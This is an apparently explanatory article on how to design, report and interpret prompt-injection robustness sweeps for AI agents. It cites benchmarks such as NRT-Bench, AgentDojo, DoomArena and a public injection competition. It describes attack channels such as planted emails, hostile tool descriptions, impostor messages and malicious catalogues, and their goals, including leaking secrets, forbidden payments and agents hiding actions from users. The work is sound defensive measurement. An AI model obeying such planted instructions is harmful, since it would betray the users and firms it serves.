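| ASR@200 | Low visibility | High visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Email body | 10% | 20% |
| Email body and calendar invitations | 10% | 60% |

A tester who changes one axis at a time never runs the bottom right cell. Widening the scope from the starting cell adds nothing, and raising visibility adds 10 points, so the tester would predict 20% for an attacker with both, but the true figure is 60%. The firm might then leave calendar invitations unfiltered because they appeared harmless. In the larger grid, this method also tests the tool description only in the impossible cell, where the publisher doesn't know its own tool.

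Jain and colleagues found a real interaction, but it was between whether the defender had a memory and whether the attacker's instructions assumed that memory, not between scope and visibility. They ran 54 contests for each combination.

| Attacker's instructions assume | Defender starts afresh | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh defender each round | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| A continuing conversation | 3.7% | 14.8% |

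Memory lowered the success rate by 26 points in the first row and raised it by 11 in the second. The rise alone could be chance, but the difference between the two effects is too large to be chance. Adding the separate changes to the top left cell would predict a success rate of −22% for the bottom right cell, which is impossible.

Finding an interaction takes more data than finding a simple difference, because the estimate combines the errors of four cells. In the invented table, the interaction is 60 − 20 − 10 + 10 = 40 points. With 50 separate scenarios per cell, the 95% interval is about ±21 points, and with 25 it is about ±30. Either design could easily miss an interaction of 15 points.

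A factorial design also uses runs efficiently, because each run provides information about every axis. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* notes that such designs often need substantially fewer participants than separate experiments with the same statistical power. But this saving applies to average effects, which can mislead. In the invented table, high visibility adds 30 points on average, but 10 in one row and 50 in the other. A sweep should therefore report the result for each cell.

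With more axes, the full grid may be too large to run. Three axes with two levels each give 8 cells, and seven give 128. A fractional design runs a planned subset, but it may not be able to separate some effects from each other. Suppose the tester adds a third axis, a weak or strong attacker model, and runs only four of the eight cells. The strong model attacks where scope and visibility are both low or both high, and the weak model attacks in the other two cells. If the attacker model makes no difference, the invented rates still apply. The strong model then averages 35% and the weak one 15%, so the tester would attribute the difference to the model when it comes from the interaction between scope and visibility.

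A larger subset can avoid this problem. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) ran 167 configurations of a document-search system with eight design choices, enough to estimate all 28 interactions between pairs of choices. Each combination had between one and seven runs, so some estimates were much less precise than others. For a grid of eight or nine cells, running every cell is better.

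### What to hold constant

Two cells show the effect of an axis only if they differ on that axis alone, so the user's task, the attacker's goal, the agent software, the defence, the success check and the attacker model must stay the same. Rashidi kept the agent software, the scorer and the 20 scenarios the same across four studies, which varied the injection's position, its wording, the turn limit and the model family.

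Agent software is easy to overlook because results are usually named after the model. In Jain and colleagues' competition, which used a single small model, success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the defenders' harnesses. A sweep that runs each model in its maker's own software compares products. That may be what a buyer wants, but the difference can't be attributed to the models.

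The planted text is harder to hold constant. Using identical text in every cell, as Sakib and colleagues did, isolates the effect of location for that text. However, an attacker would tailor the text to the location, and an adaptive search writes new text each time. With an adaptive search, the tester instead holds constant the attacker model, prompts, starting examples and number of attempts. Identical text is better for explaining a difference between scopes, while adaptive search is better for estimating what an attacker could achieve with each scope.

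AgentSecBench, by Alpay and Alpay, uses another helpful control: it reruns each attacked task without the attack. It has eight pairs of attacked and clean tasks for each of three attacks: an instruction in a document, another customer's secret among the retrieved records, and a tool output that calls for a forbidden tool. Six set-ups (five defences and no defence) received the same pairs on two models, for a total of 3 × 8 × 2 × 6 × 2 = 576 runs. No clean run produced the attacker's outcome, so every success in the attacked runs came from the attack.

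Because the tasks were identical, we can compare the effect of each defence attack by attack. One defence, which put markers around untrusted text, cut forbidden tool calls from 15 of 16 runs to 11, but leaks of the secret rose from 3 of 16 to 9. These large changes partly cancelled out, so the average over the three attacks rose only from 37.5% to 43.8%. The design carries over to current agents, but the figures don't, because the models were very small (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) and the attacks were fixed.

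### Changing names without changing the threat

Some details that seem irrelevant to security, such as tool names, also have to stay constant. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) changed the names of tools in three benchmarks but kept the task, the harmful action and the scoring rules the same. The study comprised 28,904 runs.

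Agent Security Bench gives the agent a hostile tool, often with a revealing name such as "DNSPoisoning". The researchers replaced such names with neutral ones such as "DNSConfiguration". MCPTox hides the attack in a tool's description and usually gives the tool a neutral name, so there they replaced neutral names with revealing ones. In AgentDojo, they gave a threatening name to an ordinary tool that the attack needed.

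| Benchmark and change | Model | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, neutral names | GPT-5-mini | 36.7% | 48.3% |
| Agent Security Bench, neutral names | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 34.1% |
| MCPTox, threatening names | GPT-5-mini | 32.0% | 21.0% |
| MCPTox, threatening names | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 4.9% |
| AgentDojo, threatening name | GPT-4o-mini | 22.7% | 22.2% |

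A control on MCPTox casts doubt on the obvious explanation, that threatening words make the model more cautious. Neutral names with the same length, capitalisation and number of tokens as the threatening ones lowered GPT-5-mini's rate by 8.5 points, compared with 11 points for the threatening names. The new names on Agent Security Bench may also have changed what the tools appeared to do. The researchers tried to write closely matched neutral names for 32 tools, but only 10 passed a blind check that the name still described the same function, so they didn't run that test.

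The tester should treat this sensitivity differently depending on who chooses the name. A hostile publisher can pick whatever name works best, so the name is part of the attack and the tester should report the highest rate found. If the benchmark's designer chose the name, the change in the score measures how much the result depends on an arbitrary choice. In the firm's sweep, every assistant should see the same tool names, and the tester could repeat a few cells with other names.

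Two sets of MCPTox runs turned out to have identical inputs, yet their rates for GPT-5-mini differed by about two points. Deliberately repeating one cell of a sweep also shows how much results vary between runs. In AgentDojo, the agent also completed 5.2 points more of the tasks that didn't involve the renamed tool. The researchers couldn't explain this difference, but they suggest that the hosted model may have changed during the study. That possibility is the reason to run cells in mixed order. If the tester finished one cell in March and the next in April, a model update could look like an effect of scope.

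Crashed runs can also bias a comparison. On Agent Security Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no usable plan in 4.1% of runs with the original names and 5.9% with neutral ones. Karamchandani and colleagues calculated the effect in three ways: excluding these runs, counting them as failed attacks, and counting them as successful attacks. The increase was between 12.0 and 13.9 points in all three, so the choice didn't change the conclusion.

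### Utility in every cell

A sweep should report utility alongside ASR, because an assistant that only apologises would also have a low ASR. In preliminary results from Asif and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower rate of unsafe completions than Llama-3.3-70B (4% vs. 7%) but completed only 72% of legitimate tasks, compared with 97% for Llama.

Utility under attack depends on the attacker, so one utility figure per assistant isn't enough. A hostile tool description, for instance, may disrupt every task that needs the tool. Measuring this requires no extra runs, since the tester can check in each run both whether the assistant completed the user's task and whether the attacker succeeded.

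Measuring benign utility requires clean runs. The tester should make a clean version of each scope that replaces the attacker's text with a harmless invitation or tool description, because extra material can affect the agent even when nobody has tampered with it. Running 50 clean scenarios four times for each of five agents and three scopes takes 3,000 episodes, less than 1% of the full grid.

All agents need the same retry rule. In Jain and colleagues' competition, defenders passed 92.9% of ordinary tasks on the first attempt and 97.4% when allowed up to three attempts, with a new question each time. A 4.5-point gap between two agents could therefore come entirely from different retry rules.

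### What a published sweep must state

Existing guidance covers only part of sweep design. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes both red-team testing and agent evaluation. For repeated attacks, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the attempt budgets in advance and reporting the attack generator, judge, stopping rule, dependence among attempts and uncertainty. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) adds details of the agent and its environment to the list of things to report, and notes that publishing code doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce a result.

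Details are easy to lose. Jain and colleagues released their scenarios, code and transcripts, but they had not recorded the exact cost of the calls, the providers' model revisions or which model judged the ordinary tasks in the competition. For others to repeat a sweep, its report must state:

- the systems: model versions and settings, system prompts, agent software, defences, tools with their versions and permissions, and the initial memory and records;
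- the scenarios: user tasks, attacker goals, how the tester selected them, and which scenarios or cells the tester dropped and why;
- the attacker in each cell: where it can write, what it knows beforehand and what feedback it gets;
- any help the attack writer had beyond that, such as the reference answers and scoring criteria that the generator in *On Task, Off Track* (2026) receives;
- the budget and its unit, with rehearsals separate from live attempts, and whether the attacker knew its limit;
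- the attack: attacker model, prompts, number of searches, any fixed texts, and what the attacker remembers between attempts and between scenarios;
- the stopping rule, the order of the runs and their dates;
- the success check, including whether an agent that acts and then refuses counts as a success for the attacker;
- the number of crashed runs in each cell and how the tester counted them;
- the results for every scenario in every cell: attempts made, the first success, total successes if the search continued, benign utility and utility under attack;
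- the uncertainty: how the tester calculated the intervals, and which comparisons they chose before seeing the results. Comparing five agents in pairs across nine cells takes 90 tests, of which four or five would appear significant at the 5% level even if all the agents were equally robust.

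## How to compare agents whose weaknesses differ

After the sweep, the office manager's firm has a success rate for each of the five assistants in every cell, and it must choose one assistant. The choice is easy if one is the most robust in every cell. Otherwise, the assistants have different weaknesses, and the firm must decide how much each attacker matters.

### Dominance

Agent A dominates agent B across a sweep if A's attack success rate is at least as low as B's in every cell and lower in at least one. A firm choosing between them can then rule out B without deciding which attackers matter most. The comparison should also include utility as another column, where higher is better.

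Dominance becomes rarer as the sweep grows. If two agents' results were unrelated from cell to cell, one would dominate the other half the time with two cells, but only once in 256 times with nine. Sampling error makes it rarer still. If agent A is more robust in all nine cells and has a 90% chance of scoring better in each, it will score better in all nine only 39% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A tester who finds no dominant agent should check whether the reversals are larger than chance would produce. Some are, such as those between tool outputs and tool descriptions for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1.

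### Weights, worst cases and thresholds

Suppose attackers who send emails succeed against agent A in 2% of scenarios and against agent B in 10%. Attackers who write tool descriptions succeed in 30% against A and 12% against B. Neither agent dominates. If the second threat carries a share *w* of the total weight, the average rates are

A: 2(1 − w) + 30w = 2 + 28w

B: 10(1 − w) + 12w = 10 + 2w.

Agents A and B are equal when 26w = 8, where w is the weight on tool descriptions, so B is preferable when w is above about 31%. In general, the break-even weight is A's advantage under the first threat divided by the sum of the two agents' advantages, which here is 8 / (8 + 18).

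Other rules can give other answers.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 16% | 11% | B |
| Average, 90% of the weight on emails | 4.8% | 10.2% | A |
| Worst cell | 30% | 12% | B |
| At most 15% in every cell | Fails | Passes | B |
| At most 5% in every cell | Fails | Fails | Neither |
| Number of cells at or below 5% | 1 | 0 | A |

With equal weights, the ranking depends on how the tester divides up the threats. If the tester splits emails into sender, subject and body, each with the same rates as before, tool descriptions carry only a quarter of the weight. A's average is then 9% and B's 10.5%, so A wins although neither agent has changed. A better weight for each threat is the number of attempts the firm expects multiplied by the cost of a success. If nine in ten attempts come by email, but a success through a tool description costs ten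 times as much, tool descriptions carry about 53% of the weight.

The worst-case rule needs no weights, and it suits an attacker who can choose among all the threats and will pick the most effective one. But if one attacker in the sweep has all the capabilities of the others, its cell should be the worst, and the rule ignores the other cells. The firm might then choose an assistant because it resists a hostile tool publisher that the firm will never encounter, and accept worse results against attacks sent by ordinary email.

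A threshold suits a firm that knows how much risk it can tolerate, but a small measurement error near the limit can change whether an agent passes. With 50 scenarios, an agent with a true rate of 12% would have a measured rate above a 15% limit about one time in four.

### Malicious users and malicious catalogues

*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is a framework that adds attackers to existing agent benchmarks. A tester specifies which part of the environment is hostile, which attack to use and what counts as success. In one experiment, a malicious user tried to get an airline's agent to grant unauthorised compensation or upgrades. In another, a shop's agent served an innocent customer but consulted a product catalogue containing an attack designed to extract the customer's name and ZIP code. The experiments used 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks, and the results are averages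 over three trials without a defence.

| Model | ASR, malicious user | Benign utility, airline | ASR, malicious catalogue | Benign utility, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 47.3% | 34.8% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.0% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7% | 44.0% | 39.1% | 67.2% |

Boisvert and colleagues conclude that no agent dominates across the threat models. They argue this mostly from the trade-off between attack success and utility, but the attack success rates alone also support it. Claude resisted the malicious user best, and GPT-4o mini resisted the catalogue attack best. By the formula above, GPT-4o mini has a lower average attack success rate than Claude when the catalogue attack has more than 28% of the weight. The reversal between Claude and GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because their 4.3-point gap under the catalogue attack could be due to chance.

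GPT-4o mini dominates GPT-4o on attack success alone, but neither dominates when utility is included, because GPT-4o mini completed about half as many airline tasks and well under half as many shop tasks. Attacks may have succeeded less often against it simply because it was less able to do what the attacker wanted.

The table is better for comparing models within a column than for comparing columns. Boisvert and colleagues attribute Claude's jump from 2.7% to 39.1% to the change in threat model, but the tasks, the attacker's goal and how the agent was built also changed.

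A web experiment with the same models shows a limit of weighted averages. The attacker could buy a banner advertisement, a pop-up or both, each containing hidden instructions. These are the attack success rates on a shopping site with 192 tasks.

| Model | Banner | Pop-up | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.6% | 42.7% | 97.4% |

An attacker who buys both advertisements succeeds slightly more often against Claude, even though averaging the first two columns would make Claude look much more robust, with an attack success rate of about 42% against 64%. If the two advertisements had worked independently, the attacker would have succeeded against Claude about 66% of the time. A weighted average describes a mixture of attackers who each have one advertisement. It is a poor guide to how often an attacker with both will succeed, so the table should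 have a separate cell for that attacker.

### NRT-Bench's simulated control room

These models date from 2024. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared newer ones in a simulated nuclear control room. Five agents with different roles, such as reactor operator and safety advisor, run the plant together. All five use the same model, so each result describes that model acting as the whole team. The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, including controlling the reaction and removing heat from the core. An attack succeeds if the plant loses any of these functions, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

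The attacker has four channels:

- an outsider sends regulatory notices, public inquiries or requests for work;
- an impostor claims to belong to management or maintenance;
- a compromised supplier sends technical advisories or draft changes to procedures;
- a compromised auxiliary agent gives the operators false information.

An attack session has up to ten turns. In the black-box setting, the attacker learns after each turn whether a defence blocked the message, sees short excerpts of the agents' reactions, and is told the plant's general condition and whether any safety function was disturbed. In the white-box setting, the attacker also sees the full changes in the plant's state, the defences' reasons and all messages between the agents. Lee and colleagues ran only the black-box setting, so NRT-Bench doesn't yet show how much the extra information helps the attacker.

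The main experiment has eight cells, which vary the system but not the attacker (the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash). The plant starts either in normal operation or with a small coolant leak. Ten guardrails, which check or block messages and actions, are either all on or all off. The safety advisor, which can advise but not veto, is either absent or present. Each cell has 72 sessions per model, apart from a few lost to errors. The table shows how often the plant lost a safety function.

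| Plant | Guardrails | Advisor | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Off | Present | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Normal | Off | Absent | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Normal | On | Present | 1.4% | 43.1% |
| Normal | On | Absent | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Leak | Off | Present | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| Leak | Off | Absent | 23.6% | 40.8% |
| Leak | On | Present | 29.2% | 33.3% |
| Leak | On | Absent | 29.2% | 44.4% |
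| All cells | | | 23.7% | 37.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lower rate in seven of the eight cells. It is seven points worse in the eighth, the leak with the guardrails off and the advisor present, so it does not dominate. With 72 sessions per model, a seven-point gap could easily be chance, but the overall gap of 13.8 points is much too large to be chance.

The defences also worked differently for the two models. During normal operation with the guardrails on, adding the advisor cut GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 20.8% to 1.4%, while Claude's rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. Claude's rise alone could be chance, but the difference between the two effects is hard to explain that way. The advisor runs on the model under test, so each team had a different model as its advisor. This may explain the difference, because the session logs show that Claude, as the advisor, approved many requests from impostors that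 GPT-5.4-mini rejected.

### Fresh attacks and replayed attacks

Lee and colleagues then added two open-weight models and tested all four by replaying 149 recorded sessions. Every model received the same messages in the same order, whatever it answered. In the grid, by contrast, the attacker had written new messages for each model and adapted them to that model's responses.

| Model | Sessions lost (of 149) | Rate | Lost by this model only | Also lost by another model |
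|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 | 11.4% | 13 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17 | 11.4% | 8 | 9 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 18 | 12.1% | 9 | 9 |

GPT-5.4-mini's clear advantage under fresh attacks disappeared under replayed ones. Claude ranks higher in the replay, but a gap of only four sessions doesn't establish that it is more robust.

Part of the reason is how the replayed sessions were selected. The replay excludes the cell where GPT-5.4-mini did best. Without that cell, the grid averages would be about 27% for GPT-5.4-mini and 37% for Claude, so the omission explains about four points of the original gap. The replay also includes only sessions with at least three attacker turns. A session ends as soon as the plant loses a safety function, so this rule removed every attack that succeeded within two turns. Most successes in the benchmark come within the first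 three turns.

The replayed messages may also have favoured Claude. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of them came from attacks on a "seed" model and may target that model's weaknesses. The seed model was probably GPT-5.4-mini. The missing cell dropped out because its recorded attacks all received low scores, which fits GPT-5.4-mini's 1.4% there but not Claude's 43.1%. If so, Claude faced messages written in response to GPT-5.4-mini's behaviour rather than its own.

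A replay uses the same attacks on every model, so each session can be compared across models without differences in the attacker's luck. But it can't measure what happens when the attacker adapts to the model. A firm should give more weight to the grid if it is worried about a persistent attacker, and to the replay if it is worried about attacks copied from elsewhere.

### Testing the claim of disjoint failures

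In the replay, 50 sessions (33.6%) defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses hardly overlap. We can test this by comparing these counts with those that other patterns of overlap would have produced at the same four success rates.

| Pattern | Sessions that defeat at least one model |
|---|---|
| Nested: attacks that beat a stronger model also beat every weaker one | 18 |
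| Independent: one model's failure says nothing about another's | 55 |
| Disjoint: no attack beats two models | 65 |
| Observed | 50 |

If the models failed independently, the chance that all four survive a session would be (132/149) × (136/149) × (131/149) × (132/149) = 63%. The other 37% of sessions, about 55, would defeat at least one model. The observed number of such sessions is slightly lower, so the failures overlap a little more than independent ones would. Thirteen sessions defeated two or more models, compared with about nine expected under independence.

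No session defeated all four models, but that is almost no evidence either way. With success rates around 11%, we would expect 0.02 such sessions out of 149 if successes were independent across models. The data do rule out full nesting, because then only 18 different sessions would have defeated at least one model.

These results don't show that each model has its own stable weaknesses. Lee and colleagues replayed each session only once per model, and the same model can respond differently to the same messages. If luck largely decided which sessions succeeded, two runs of a single model would also fail in mostly different sessions. Replaying the 149 sessions twice on each model would show how much of the apparent difference between models is luck.

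The same doubt applies to the breakdown by type of attack. When the attacker impersonated an authority, GPT-5.4-mini lost 7 of 31 sessions (22.6%) and Qwen lost 2 of 31 (6.5%), a difference that could be due to chance. On the larger grid, GPT-5.4-mini did better than Claude against all four types of attack.

If failures differ between models, a firm could allow an action only when several models all approve it. Lee and colleagues calculate that a panel of four models would have blocked every attack in the replay. They call this an upper bound on the benefit, since a real attacker could adapt to the panel. The panel would also block more legitimate work. If each model wrongly rejected 5% of legitimate actions, independently of the others, the panel would reject 19%.

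### Attacks that transfer between models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The attacker could write to one place in the agent's input, saw the conversation up to that point and knew the exact action to aim for. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent also hid what it had done from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

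The researchers then selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine per pairing of model and scenario, and ran each once on every model that could process it. The results depended heavily on which model the attack had originally succeeded against.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 44–81% on each |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (150 attacks) | 12–69% on each |
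| Qwen3 VL 235B (276 attacks) | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Only 2.5% of the attacks in the whole collection, or about 67, succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least 22 of these had succeeded against it before, so fewer than 2% of the attacks taken from other models worked on it.

These results are closer to the nested pattern. If they hold generally, a buyer could rank agents in nearly a single order, and adding weaker models to a panel with a strong one would gain little. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), Dziemian, one of the organisers, infers that an attacker who can break the most robust model can probably break all the others.

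Even 44% is high for a single rerun, because attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time, but not always. An attack taken from Opus 4.5 was therefore almost as likely to work on a different model as many attacks were to work a second time on the same one.

### Why the two studies differ

The studies measured overlap on different sets of attacks. The competition's transfer test used only attacks that had already succeeded, while most sessions in the NRT-Bench replay defeated no model. A fairer comparison uses only the NRT-Bench sessions that defeated a given model. On average, these sessions also defeated each of the other models 17% of the time, compared with a success rate of about 11% over all sessions. The gap between the studies is therefore smaller than "nearly disjoint" and "44–81%" suggest, but it remains large.

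The models also differed more in the competition. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Opus 4.5, whereas the success rates against the four models in the replay were within 3.4 points of each other. An attack that gets past a very robust model is likely to be strong, but when four models are similarly robust, getting past one is no harder than getting past the others.

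The attacks also differed in form. The competition's attacks were single texts that agents could read in any run. The replayed NRT-Bench attacks were conversations in which later messages responded to what one team of agents had done. If another team reacts differently to the opening message, the later messages may no longer make sense. Replay therefore probably understates how well the underlying strategy would transfer.

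Participants could adapt a text that worked on one model for use on others, which probably raised the competition's transfer rates. One family of 63 near-identical texts, all from one participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues warn that such reuse may inflate the results.

Easy scenarios may also explain some of the asymmetry. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, so the 44 attacks from it all come from scenarios where even the most robust model failed. Other models may fail in those scenarios against almost any attack. The attacks on Qwen3 VL presumably come from many more scenarios, including some where nobody broke Opus 4.5. Comparing transfer rates within the same scenario would separate the effect of attack strength from that of scenario difficulty.

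Neither study settles whether models generally share their weaknesses. The competition provides good evidence that strong attacks on a robust model often work on other models, at least in the scenarios where the robust model can be broken. NRT-Bench provides weaker evidence that models of similar robustness fail on different attacks. If both are true, which is possible, a firm choosing between two similarly robust assistants may have to weigh their different weaknesses, even if a third assistant is much more robust than both against almost every attack.

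The averages behind the competition's overall ranking also aren't all comparable, because three models couldn't process images and skipped the computer-use scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in those scenarios. Without them, it would still have ranked last, but by a much smaller margin.

### Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn rankings

Rankings can also change with the number of turns. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks. They tested the base models, without a deployed product's system prompts, filters or other controls. The attacker is the user, who tries to obtain things like hate speech, so the results concern jailbreaks and provide little evidence about text planted in an agent's tools. These are nine of the models.

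| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Multi-turn rank (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | 11 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 14 |
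| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | 15 |

Conley and Chang emphasise how much the order changes. Nova 2 Lite moves from twelfth on single prompts to first on multi-turn attacks, and GPT-5.4's rate rises ninefold. But many comparisons between models don't depend on how the two kinds of attack are weighted. Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest single-turn rate of the 15 models and the second-lowest multi-turn rate, so it does better on both than every other model except Nova 2 Lite. Nova 2 Lite would have the lower average only if multi-turn attacks carried more than 91% of the weight.

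The choice between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite depends much more on the weights, and the two models break even when multi-turn attacks get 65% of the weight. Cisco also publishes a leaderboard that ranks models using both kinds of test. When one model does better on one kind and the other model on the other, their order on such a list depends on how the publisher combines the results.

Nova 2 Lite's low multi-turn rate is weak evidence of robustness. If the goals are the same, allowing extra turns can't weaken an attacker's best attack, so the fall from 34% in single-turn tests to 8% in multi-turn tests suggests that the two sets of tests had different goals or that the multi-turn attacks were poorly suited to this model. The report's categories suggest that the goals differed, since the single-turn results list types of content such as profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn results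 list categories such as murder and prompt extraction.

Conley and Chang also propose manual review for any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. This rule flags eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite and GPT-5.4. It helps find models whose single-turn score would mislead a buyer, but it measures inconsistency rather than risk, so it would not flag a model that failed 80% of both kinds of test.

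## What a sweep says about the risk in deployment

Suppose the office manager's firm has chosen an assistant and must now decide whether to connect it to the payment tool. The firm needs to know how much money it could lose, and an attack success rate is only part of the answer.

### From success rate to expected loss

The expected loss per year from one kind of attacker is a product of five factors:

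expected loss = exposures × chance of meeting an attack × success rate × chance that nothing stops it × damage.

Exposures are the occasions when the agent might read an attacker's text, such as the web pages it opens in a year. The chance of meeting an attack is the share of exposures that contain one. The success rate applies once the agent has read the text. After that, the manager may still refuse to confirm the payment, or the bank may reverse it.

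A sweep measures only the attack's success rate, and only for the attacker in the tested cell. If the tester ran it with filters on, the rate already reflects what they block, so the firm would understate the risk if it counted the filters again when estimating the chance that nothing stops the attack.

The table gives a worked example for two attackers. The success rates are Claude Opus 5's on the IPI benchmark, and all the other inputs are invented.

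| Factor | Planted web pages | Targeted emails |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures per year | 200,000 pages opened | 1 (the firm itself) |
| Chance of meeting an attack | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Success rate | 0.2% (1 attempt) | 2.0% (15 attempts) |
| Chance that nothing stops it | 50% | 50% |
| Damage | 2,000 euros | 200,000 euros |
| Expected loss per year | 4 euros | 200 euros |

The mass attacker plants the same text on many pages, and the assistant opens one of them only about twice a year. The targeted attacker sends 15 emails to one firm, so the right success rate is ASR@15. Using the single-attempt rate would have given an estimate of 20 euros instead of 200. Even 2.0% is probably too low for the targeted attacker, who can write new attacks for that firm, while the benchmark only replays stored ones.

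An average loss of 200 euros a year also doesn't show that the firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing 200,000 euros. A firm that couldn't survive such a loss should judge the risk by that chance rather than by the average.

Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any of them changes the result tenfold. The firm's figure of 1 planted page in 100,000 is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, and testing the assistant won't make it more accurate.

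The factors can also depend on one another. In Ma and colleagues' tests, one successful text looked like an ordinary bill. A manager who catches half of all fraudulent payments might approve nearly all of those requested by such a text, so the firm needs to know how likely it is that nothing else stops an attack once it has fooled the assistant.

### What zero successes show

Some recent tests found no successful attacks. If each of *n* independent trials succeeds with chance *p*, all of them fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is below 5% when *p* is above about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no success in *n* trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*. (The two-sided intervals given earlier for 25 and 50 scenarios have a slightly higher upper limit, about 3.7/*n*.) The bound holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as the tested ones, so a tester who tries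 one email a thousand times can't apply it to a different email.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios with "auto mode" switched on and ten attempts per scenario (1,290 in total). Auto mode combines probes, which flag suspicious tool outputs before the model acts on them, with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. If every attempt counts as a trial, the success rate per attempt is below 0.23%; if every scenario does, the share of scenarios that ten attempts would break is below 2.3%.

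The scenario figure is safer, because attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. But even 129 may overstate the number of independent trials. Anthropic curated the scenarios instead of drawing them at random, and the professional red-teamers who wrote the attacks may have reused ideas. If the attacks were variations on 20 strategies, each of which auto mode either always catches or always misses, the bound would be 3/20, or 15%.

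The attacks may also be old. In its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says red-teamers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and it then tried them on other models. The July card's results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards are identical to those in the May card, so the attacks seem to be the same. If so, nobody rewrote them to get past auto mode, and the zero doesn't apply to an attacker who does.

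A public challenge produced a much longer run of failed attacks. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, describes giving an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 its own email address and inviting strangers to make it leak a secret file. Willison (2026) reports that 2,000 people eventually made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per email would be below 0.05%.

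The attempts weren't independent, partly because the agent remembered earlier emails. After a few hundred emails, it began skipping some as probable injections, and around the 500th it noted that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Irarrázaval also processed emails in batches, and obvious attacks early in a batch made the agent more suspicious of the rest. According to the website ToolHalla, Irarrázaval then changed the set-up so that the agent processed each email in a fresh context.

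The attackers' emails were also related, with one person sending 20 variations in four minutes. Counting people instead of emails gives a bound of 0.15%, and most of those people relied on single emails rather than building up a conversation.

The challenge also differed from ordinary office work in that an agent could have earned a perfect score by ignoring every email. The office assistant might receive one planted invoice among a hundred real ones, and it has to act on the real ones.

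Even if the 0.05% success rate is accurate, a persistent attacker could still succeed. At that rate, someone who sent 1,000 independent emails would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. In Anthropic's tests of the same model with a graphical interface, an automated attacker achieved 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts.

The loss formula counts only successful attacks, so it leaves out the damage done by failed ones. The failed attacks cost about $500 in model fees, or 8 cents per email, and the volume of messages led Google to suspend the agent's account, which took three days to restore.

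### Models and the systems around them

A success rate can describe a model alone or a product with its safeguards. Anthropic's browser tests measured both for several models. These are the results with extended thinking.

| Model | Safeguards tested | Successful attempts, off | Successful attempts, on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Those in use in May 2026 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 81 of 129 | 5 of 129 |
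| Opus 4.8 | Auto mode | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | Auto mode | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | Auto mode | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The widely quoted 31.5% is the share of attempts that succeeded. An attacker with ten attempts broke 63% of the scenarios, so a buyer who compared 31.5% with "0 of 129 scenarios" would be comparing a rate per attempt with a rate per scenario.

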